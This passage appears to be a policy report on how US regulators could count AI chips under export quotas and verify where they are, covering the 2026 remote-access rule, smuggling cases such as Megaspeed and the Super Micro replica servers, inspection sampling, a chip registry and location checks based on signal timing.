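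The rule covers the chips counted under the 2025 allocations and also somewhat weaker data center chips that did not count toward a country's 790 million TPP. BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, so building a chip into a foreign server does not exempt it. A company could not simply reuse the totals from an inventory it had built for the 2025 rule.

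### Counting without a limit in five countries

BIS set no quantity limit for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries for which it introduced a license requirement in November. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for American companies there depends on monthly reports. According to Morrison Foerster, the company that exports, reexports or transfers the chips must file these reports, so the American buyer may not be the one reporting.

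For these countries, BIS should therefore receive a license application or a report for most lawful shipments. That would be a better record of deliveries than the one it planned for the 2025 country allocations, because reports on completed shipments show what arrived, not only what BIS approved. The reports would come every month, compared with every six months for validated end users. But they won't cover chips already in these countries on November 19, 2026, so BIS would need a starting inventory to calculate an installed base from them.

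The exemption for American companies does not remove the 12 million TPP threshold. If an American cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier may still need a license for the next delivery. BIS would have to compare shipment reports with customer information to notice this, because a report that an American company received chips does not by itself show who uses them.

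### The arguments over the November rule

The government's main argument is that renting had become a way around the existing controls. A Chinese company needed a license to buy advanced chips for a data center in Malaysia, but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension" of the old ones and argues that rented chips can train models for military and intelligence work just as well as purchased ones. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency adds that it still wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

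This argument is convincing about the purpose, because a limit on ownership achieves little if the same customer can rent without limit. It also explains the threshold, which exempts small rentals.

Companies object more to what the rule implies about the past. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Data centers that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had previously treated such rentals as outside its rules. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes guidance under which legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using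 their chips "until further notice".

An operator that signed a five-year contract relying on those statements can fairly object to the deadline and to any penalties for past conduct, but that is no reason to leave remote access out of future counts. Uncertainty about linked sites is a more practical problem, because an operator can't comply with a threshold if it doesn't know what to add up. BIS may have had less say in the wording than usual. Its press release attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

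Governments in the region are also worried. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, Singapore's government told reporters that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws, and it is discussing the details with American officials. BIS has threatened import restrictions and new license requirements against countries that tolerate evasion, but it has some reason to stay on good terms with Singapore, because local authorities can investigate a data center's customers far more easily than officials in Washington can.

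### The Gulf totals

The United States has also agreed to quantities outside any published rule. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized the Emirati AI company G42 and its Saudi counterpart, Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Reuters had reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there.

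These figures are not in TPP, and they are hard to convert because people in the industry often use "GB300" for a single graphics processor, although Nvidia's GB300 unit contains two. Based on Nvidia's specifications, each processor has a TPP of about 60,000. The authorization for each company therefore comes to 2.1 billion TPP if the 35,000 refers to processors and 4.2 billion if it refers to pairs. Even the lower figure is more than two and a half times what the 2025 rule allotted to a country.

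"Equivalent" is also ambiguous if the buyer wants a different chip. By TPP, 35,000 GB300 processors equal about 133,000 H200s, but only about 88,000 by 8-bit speed, which many customers care about more. The announcement gave no formula, so it's unclear which number G42 could use.

The Commerce Department's conditions required "rigorous security and reporting," which Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes and describes as one of several ideas from the 2025 rule that have survived in individual deals. The two companies' reports may well be more detailed than anything BIS asked of small buyers. But a deal for one company doesn't come with a public regulation, so outsiders can't tell whether a company can replace a failed chip without using more of its quota, or whether chips that an American company installs in Abu Dhabi and rents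 to G42 count toward G42's 35,000.

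## Which other records can confirm or contradict a reported total?

If a company reports that it holds 14,000 H100s, the seller and the carrier usually have records of those chips too, and a customs office probably registered their arrival. A regulator can check the company's figure against these records.

The check starts with a balance:

opening stock + receipts − transfers out − retirements = expected stock

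expected stock − counted stock = unexplained difference

Suppose a Kenyan cloud company starts the year with 10,000 H100s. It receives 6,000 more, sells 1,500 to a company in Poland and scraps 50 that have failed. It should end the year with 14,450, but a count gives 13,900. The unexplained difference is 550 chips, or 8.7 million TPP.

A difference of this size may well have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the company recorded 320 chips as received when the supplier shipped them on December 28, and they are still in transit. Another 180 may be at a repair shop. That would leave 50 chips unexplained, and the regulator has to decide whether they are worth investigating.

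The regulator also needs a separate balance for each chip model, because a count of all chips doesn't show substitutions. If the company secretly sells 100 B200s, newer Nvidia chips with about 36,000 TPP each, and replaces them with 100 used H100s, the number of chips stays the same but the company has lost 2 million TPP.

A company can easily exaggerate how many chips it has retired, so it helps to know how many normally fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate the Kenyan company would lose 50 or 60 chips a year, so its figure of 50 is plausible, while 500 would need explaining. But the rate comes from only about five replacements a year at one well-run site, so a regulator could use it to choose whom to question but not to reject a claim.

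A difference of zero can also be misleading. Suppose the Kenyan company bought another 1,000 H100s, sold them to a smuggler the same week and recorded neither transaction. The number of chips in its books would still match the number in its racks, so the regulator could discover the extra 1,000 only from someone else's record of the delivery.

### The same equation for plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have used this balance for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, calls the unexplained difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

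MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end.

At a plant that processes plutonium in liquid or powder form, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero, because some of the material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, a difference of 80 kilograms might be only measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Chips are much easier to account for because they have serial numbers and, like sealed fuel assemblies at a reactor, can be counted one by one.

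BIS has much weaker powers than the IAEA, however. Countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material have to report it and admit inspectors. When one such country sends plutonium to another, both report the shipment and the agency compares the reports. Kenya has no such duty for chips, and BIS dropped its own delivery verifications for most goods in 2015. Nuclear material also tends to stay in a few known facilities, whereas 1,000 H100s fit into 125 servers that could be in any data center.

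Even the IAEA's powers did not help with material that a government had never declared. Avellar and Grunewald write that the agency's early reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a wider range of information about each country as a whole. A chip regulator would likewise have to look for buyers missing from its list, because balances for the listed companies would not reveal them.

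### Who has the records?

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| License file | BIS and the applicant | Approved buyer, item and maximum quantity | Whether anything shipped, and sales that needed no license |
| US export filing | BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs | Declared goods, quantity, value and recipient | Shipments that start outside the United States, and later resale |
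| Bill of lading or air waybill | Carrier, sender and recipient | Declared contents, parties and route | Often the chip model, and what is really in the box |
| Sales records | Manufacturer, server maker or distributor | Models, quantities, direct customer and often serial numbers | Customers further down the chain |
| Foreign customs data | The importing or exporting government | Arrivals or departures, value and a description | TPP, and sales within the country |
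| Warehouse log | Warehouse or data center operator | What came in and went out, and when | Anything the operator chose not to record |

Avellar and Grunewald describe how an exporter, an outside auditor or BIS could check a random sample of chips by comparing their documents. The checker first compares the license with the purchase order, invoice, export filing and end-use statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree, then compares the license application with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving log to see whether the goods arrived. Language models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the authority to review such documents, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically it does so.

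Sampling saves a lot of work but can miss small thefts. If 1 percent of a company's chips have suspicious paperwork, a random sample of 100 has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of 300 raises the chance to about 95 percent.

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness, below every kind of inspection they consider, because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind other companies. They expect the checks to work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication, and think they are most practical for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers.

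The low rating is fair for documents that all come from the same buyer and seller. Fortune (2026) describes court records in which a New York marketing executive allegedly looked for partners who could find customers in China to act as a front company. His business partner allegedly told him to delete every mention of China from the message. If two parties coordinate their story like this, the purchase order, invoice and end-use statement will all agree. A record from someone with no stake in the sale, such as a foreign customs officer, is stronger evidence. Avellar and Grunewald's list of documents to match contains few such records.

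### Servers that never pass through an American port

American export filings cover only goods that leave the United States, and a server can go from factory to customer without entering the country. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 1,000 H100s. One factory in Taiwan makes the chips, another builds them into servers, and an airline flies the servers straight to Kuala Lumpur. BIS may require a license for this sale under the foreign direct product rule, but there may be no American export filing because nothing left the United States. The shipment is recorded instead in Taiwanese and Malaysian customs declarations, an air waybill and private invoices.

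If the sale needed a license, BIS could require the license holder to hand over those documents, but it might not know about a sale that did not need one.

Factory records could fill part of this gap. The 2025 rule's license exception for manufacturing survived the rescission of November 2026, and it requires companies to account for the advanced chips that enter and leave each facility. If a Malaysian server factory starts with 4,000 chips, takes in 30,000 and ships 31,000, it should have 3,000 left. BIS could ask for the factory's records and compare the 31,000 chips shipped with its customers' reports or with import data.

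The record-keeping duty applies only to companies that use the exception, and a company needs the exception only where it would otherwise need a license. Now that BIS has dropped the worldwide license requirement, a factory in Malaysia may still have to keep these records while a similar one in Taiwan does not. That would be unfortunate, because many AI servers are first shipped from Taiwan.

### Where Nvidia sends its bills

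Nvidia's published sales figures can be a very misleading check on a country's total. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, Singapore accounted for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of its 2025 fiscal year. Singapore's government stated that less than 1 percent of Nvidia's sales consisted of products physically delivered there. Many customers receive their bills in Singapore but their servers elsewhere. A regulator who used the revenue to estimate the chips delivered to Singapore would have overestimated them by a factor of more than twenty.

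Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia's Singapore revenue grew from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years. The increase was a good reason to ask where the goods were going, but it did not show that they had gone to China.

Converting revenue into a number of chips adds another error. The research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue of its data center division, of which "compute" products make up 80 to 85 percent. But compute revenue also includes ordinary processors, connections between chips, cloud services and software. The count also depends on the assumed price, since $10 billion buys about 333,000 chips at $30,000 each but 250,000 at $40,000. This method is reasonable for estimating world production but much less useful for determining where the chips are.

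Nvidia's internal records are far more precise, but they generally cover only its direct customers, often server makers or distributors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that diversion probably came from a "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). To follow a chip that far, BIS would need records from the server maker, then the distributor, then a reseller that may have no office in the United States.

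### What customs offices in other countries know

A lawful sale across a border should appear twice, as an export in one country's customs data and as an import in the other's. The two figures seldom match exactly, even for ordinary goods, partly because importing countries often include freight and insurance in a shipment's value while exporting countries leave them out. Customs codes also do not record TPP, so an analyst may find only "125 computers, $38 million" and have to infer that the shipment contained 1,000 H100s.

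A complete record of one shipment can also leave the final destination unknown. In early 2025 Singapore charged several people with fraud over servers that had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. TrendForce reports that the suspects had allegedly misled server suppliers about the end users. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said officials did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination and had asked Malaysia and the United States for information (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's export data would include any onward shipment that the exporter had declared honestly.

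Later that month, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Regular reports from this monitoring would give BIS figures it can't get from its own filings. But they would count servers at the border, and smugglers have sometimes removed the chips afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling banned*. If someone removes 800 chips from 100 servers, the import figure is still correct and the servers are still in the building.

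### A registry of every chip

Most of these records can only be compared as totals. If a supplier reports 6,000 chips and a buyer reports 5,900, the regulator knows that 100 are missing but not which ones. A registry would list each chip by its serial number.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest first locating chips, through inspections and owners' reports or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then tracking them. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers because only a few companies make the chips, while the data centers may be hard to find. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include a global registry in their plan for governments to halt dangerous AI training. Avellar and Grunewald propose a smaller version, in which BIS would keep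 a central list of serial numbers and owners.

For quota purposes, each chip's entry would need at least its model and TPP, its current owner and that owner's ultimate parent, its location, and the license or exception that covered the sale. The manufacturer could create the entry, each seller could report the next buyer, and the owner could report moves and failures. BIS could then add up one buyer's purchases from several suppliers, which exporters could not do with the 2025 paperwork. If data centers in Kenya and Poland both reported the same serial number, BIS would know that at least one was wrong.

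The database would be cheap, because ten million chips with ten reports each make 100 million records, which ordinary commercial software can handle. Correcting errors would cost more. If a million chips changed hands in a year, 2 percent of the reports contained an error and each error took half an hour to resolve, BIS would need about 10,000 hours of work, or roughly six full-time employees. These rates are guesses, and the first year would probably take much more work, because owners would have to register chips they had bought long before.

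A registry could also show competitors who buys from whom, and help thieves or foreign spies find the largest clusters. BIS already keeps export filings from the public for commercial and security reasons, and could do the same with the registry. It could still let the buyer of a used chip enter the chip's serial number and learn only whether the seller was the registered owner.

Resale is a harder problem. If a reseller in Dubai sells 800 registered H100s to a buyer in Shenzhen for cash and doesn't report the sale, the registry will list them in Dubai indefinitely. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that covering reexports would take cooperation from reexporters and foreign governments, which may not be possible everywhere. Nvidia could help by refusing warranty repairs to anyone but the registered owner. Honest buyers would then insist on having the registration transferred, but a smuggler's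 customer might be willing to give up the warranty.

### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

The lowest estimates count only documented cases. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organization that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data for 2023 to 2025. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had reached Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India or Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. At that price, roughly $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would have contained around 440 chips.

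C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and it says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume. A competent smuggler is unlikely to put a restricted chip's name on a box, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

Sellers' records in China point to much larger numbers. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* summarizes a 2025 Financial Times investigation, which reported that one company in Anhui and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million worth of racks with B200s since mid-May. At $489,000 per rack, that is about 800 racks. If each held eight chips, as a standard B200 server does, they had sold about 6,500 chips, or 235 million TPP, almost a third of what the 2025 rule allotted to an ordinary country for three years.

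In 2025, the research institute CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the trade is observable that CNAS had to infer the total from indirect evidence. If all the chips were H100s, the low end would be 158 million TPP and the median about 2.2 billion.

These figures can't simply be added or averaged, because they cover different years and may include some of the same chips. CNAS's range is probably the most reliable guide to the scale, but it is too wide to use for correcting any country's total. Even if BIS knew exactly how many chips had reached China, it would not know whether to subtract them from the total for Malaysia, Singapore or India.

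### Megaspeed's imports and its data centers

The most detailed public comparison between imports and holdings concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out AI chips. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published in October 2025, used records from the trade data platform ImportGenius to trace nearly $2 billion in Nvidia products to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Most of the products came from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions.

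Bloomberg then went through customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. According to the Thai news site Thairath Online, the data showed that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that more than half belonged to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. The average price of about $34,000 per chip is believable. If every chip had only an H100's TPP, the total would be 2.15 billion, almost three times a country's allocation under the 2025 rule.

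Megaspeed's imports did not appear to match what was running in its known data centers, according to a Bloomberg report summarized on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Megaspeed started with no chips and imported more than 68,000 Blackwells, but Nvidia had seen only a few thousand in those data centers. That left more than 60,000 to explain, and normal failures would account for a few hundred a year.

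Nvidia's explanation was that chips were in warehouses, which is possible because a fast-growing company may receive servers months before a building has enough power to run them. Customs data could also count the same chips twice if Megaspeed moved them from Malaysia to Indonesia. To rule out both explanations, an investigator would need Malaysia's export records and a count of the unopened boxes. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Some of the suspicion concerned its Chinese customers, including Alibaba, but renting chips to them outside China was legal at the time, so their use of the chips would not have explained a shortage.

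Nvidia has since changed its position. It had denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, and had said it had found no evidence of diversion. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Huang said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Nvidia's earlier assurances deserved limited weight anyway, because it had sold the chips and had not seen most of them installed.

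The U.S. government began investigating Megaspeed well before the press did. According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

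A week before that statement, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Commerce's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. The two departments wrote in their statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, but they did not mention the lawyer or say how many chips the agents found in June 2025, the figure most needed for the balance.

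On December 8, 2026, prosecutors publicly tied Megaspeed to smuggling, apparently for the first time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who allegedly conspired with two men charged earlier that year to send Nvidia servers to China for Megaspeed, its customers and others. One of the two men is awaiting trial, while the other and Shao are fugitives. Oreskovic notes that the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

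Prosecutors allege that Shao used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. If so, a search of sales or customs records for Megaspeed's name would have missed some of its purchases, and the true number of chips may be higher than 136,000. The alleged scheme also used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). In that case, the server count would also have been wrong, because it would have included empty replicas.

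## Can inspections and location checks show that the chips are still there?

Shipment records can agree with one another long after the chips have been removed. If a Malaysian company's invoices, customs entries and inventory all list 1,000 H100s, someone still has to check whether 1,000 working H100s are in its racks. Inspections and location checks can do that, within limits, and they are the most direct evidence of the installed base.

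BIS could send inspectors, watch through fixed cameras, direct the owner's staff around the building by video, or ask the owner to send in a few chips. It could also have the chips answer signals from servers in known places and time the replies. Avellar and Grunewald rated all five methods:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Established |
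| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Relatively established |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Relatively established |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | Novel |
| Location check based on signal delay | High | Not invasive | Novel |

"High" means that a method is hard for state-linked buyers, shell companies and professional brokers to evade. "Medium" means that a sophisticated cheat can get around it. Avellar and Grunewald relied on their own judgment and did not test the methods, so readers shouldn't put much weight on the difference between "medium" and "high". They also considered only methods that could start within about a year.

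### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of what arrived. The inspector picks serial numbers at random, finds those chips and photographs them. BIS's own files are a poor checklist because they show everything exporters have shipped to a site over the years, not what should be there today. The inspector needs a current inventory from the owner, but most buyers have no duty to keep one. Even without a list, an inspector can notice that a building has room for only 2,000 chips when the company has supposedly installed 20,000.

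Fixed cameras let inspectors check on the chips without traveling to the site. The IAEA uses them to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors once installed them at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. The main danger is fake video, which AI can now generate in real time. Faking is harder if each camera signs its footage with a certificate stored in its hardware and is placed where another camera can film it. Suitable equipment may be hard to buy, though. The IAEA's cameras are not on the market, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they suggest records its position and the time.

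In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. The employee's responses are good evidence that the video is live but weaker evidence of location, because a server room in Johor looks much like one in Shenzhen. The employee therefore also films the outside of the building, and the camera should attach signed location data to the video.

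For a return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend the owner replacements in the meantime. Staff there could examine each chip properly, so a replica would be much less likely to pass than in a dim warehouse. A flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler could fetch one chip before the deadline, but fetching twenty from servers in several Chinese cities would be harder. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an established courier, which would make it riskier to send the chip from the wrong place. They suggest starting in a few countries with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because the receiving offices would need secure storage and trained staff.

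### How many chips does an inspector have to check?

Nobody can check every chip in a large data center by hand, so inspectors take a sample. If a share *p* of the recorded chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, each chip the inspector picks has a 95 percent chance of being there. The chance that all 59 chips in a sample are there is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

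| Share of chips missing | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 59 works about as well for 300,000 chips as for 5,000, and at small sites the inspector needs slightly fewer than the table shows. But 5 percent of a large site is a lot of computing power. Under the January 2025 rule, a national validated end user could eventually have held about 320,000 H100s in one country. Five percent of that is 16,000 chips, or 253 million TPP, almost a third of what the rule allotted to an ordinary country. If 3 percent were missing, or 9,600 chips, an inspector who checked 59 would have a one-in-six chance of finding all 59 in place.

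The formula assumes that the inspector draws the sample from the list of recorded chips. An inspector who picks chips from the racks instead will never pick a missing one, but may find chips that the owner never declared. The owner must not choose the sample or know it in advance, and must not be able to fill gaps with chips from another site. If a company has data centers in Johor and Jakarta, for example, inspectors should visit both on the same day.

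Chips also tend to go missing in groups, because smugglers usually move whole servers, and an H100 server holds eight chips. An inspector who checks all 64 chips in 8 servers therefore has an effective sample of only 8. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, the chance of noticing is only 34 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector has to look for 59 servers, which hold 472 chips.

The arithmetic also assumes that the inspector recognizes when a chip is missing. If a replica in its place passes inspection half the time, a sample of 59 chips has a 78 percent chance of revealing a 5 percent gap, and the inspector needs to sample 119 chips to raise that chance to 95 percent. If replicas always pass, the inspector can't detect the gap with a sample of any size.

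The same formula applies to return requests. If BIS asked a company to return five randomly chosen chips a month, it would check 60 in a year and have about a 95 percent chance of catching a steady 5 percent gap.

BIS could also help correct the national total by sampling a whole country's chips instead of one company's. Suppose it looked for 600 chips drawn at random from all those licensed to a country, and 30 were missing. The best estimate would be that 5 percent of the country's chips are missing, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. For a country that has used its full 790 million TPP, that means between 26 and 53 million TPP would be missing. The margin would be wider if the missing chips belonged to a few companies, and some chips might be missing for an innocent reason, such as a repair. Even so, this would correct the total far better than anything BIS could derive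 from the worldwide smuggling estimates.

### The Super Micro replicas

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the men had many of them sent on to China without a license. To deceive the manufacturer's compliance staff, the men allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposedly storing the real servers, and later relabeled and reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection.

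One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but no court has ruled on the charges against the others. The December 2026 charges over Megaspeed, which also involve replica servers, appear to extend this case.

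If the allegations are true, almost every server on display was fake. Inspectors would probably have discovered this by opening a single server and trying to switch it on, but not by comparing stickers with a list, however many they checked. Prosecutors describe the staging for the Commerce Department as an attempt and do not claim that it worked. Surveillance cameras recorded one of the three, Sun, preparing the replicas with another broker, which supports the use of cameras.

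Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should look for tampered labels, make sure that the equipment runs, and check who is showing them around, because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The strongest test is to switch a chip on and have it identify itself with a secret key stored inside it, which nobody can fake with a sticker. This is easy in a working data center but awkward in a warehouse, because an H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load and few warehouses have the wiring to run many of them. An inspector could instead take a small random sample to a place with enough power.

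### Locating a chip by the speed of light

GPS is an unreliable way to locate a chip. Its signals often can't get through a data center's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out, and they are easy to fake. Researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The paper recommends timing a signal instead.

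A "landmark" server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. If the chip is secretly in Shenzhen and a computer in Malaysia relays the messages, the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back, so the reply arrives late.

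The time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and about 300 in a vacuum. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 traveling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away by fiber. If the owner might be using a radio or satellite link, the regulator should use a limit of 1,500 kilometers, because no signal travels faster than light in a vacuum. The chip also needs some time to sign the number, so the true distance is shorter than the limit.

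Suppose the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan are more than 1,800 kilometers away, so a 10-millisecond reply proves that the chip is in neither place. But it doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within range. The test can therefore help detect smuggling to China, but it isn't precise enough for a country quota, since a chip resold from Malaysia to Singapore should move from one country's total to the other's. To rule out Singapore, about 300 kilometers away, the reply would have to arrive within 3 milliseconds if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in fiber, or within 2 if it is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum.

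Checking location is even harder near borders. Gdansk, in Poland, is about 100 kilometers from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, so a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply in less than a millisecond to rule out Kaliningrad.

### Slow replies and false ones

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 kilometers, though the cities are 7,500 kilometers apart. In IAPS's data, a round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took about as long as one to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times farther away. A chip can therefore be in the right place but respond too slowly to confirm its location. Based on some experiments with real signals, IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases, under the strict limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

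A slow reply is therefore not evidence of smuggling. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), which tests a location method for rented chips, calls timing "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply proves that the chip is near, but timing can't prove that it is far away.

Honest owners can improve their results by repeating the test. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest of, say, 20 replies is the most informative, according to a later implementation outline also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Using several landmarks also helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them. The outline cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 kilometers, with 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the limit was 79 kilometers for a B200 with many landmarks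 nearby and 298 kilometers for an older chip whose nearest landmark was farther away. A regulator would therefore get the best results near big data center hubs and would have to add landmarks elsewhere.

A dishonest owner can delay the replies, which distorts estimates of the chip's most likely position. IAPS recommends setting a maximum reply time and treating any slower reply as no proof of location. An owner could also rent a private fiber line, which avoids the detours of the public internet, so replies arrive faster than usual for the distance and the chip can seem closer than it is. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with thousands of chips could afford. But signals on a private line can't travel faster than light, so this only works where the regulator has assumed slower signals. Someone who hacked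 the landmarks could falsify the times directly.

Theft of the chip's secret key would be worse, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur could then answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by physical differences in the hardware instead of by keys. Their method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for such checks need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces. That standard is sensible if someone inspects the chips now and then, because the traces are of little use otherwise.

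IAPS concluded that a motivated and sophisticated adversary could probably get around location checks. It compared the checks to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through. The "high" rating from Avellar and Grunewald therefore looks generous, since they defined "high" to include state-linked buyers. "Medium" seems closer until someone has shown that the keys are safe.

### What a location check leaves out

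A chip has to be switched on and connected to respond to a location check, so these checks can't find chips in a warehouse or on a ship. A smuggler who diverts servers before anyone installs them never has to fake a response. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia suggested that the more than 60,000 unseen Blackwell chips were in storage. Chips in storage would not have responded, but neither would chips running in China behind a firewall, so only a visit to the warehouse could have settled the question.

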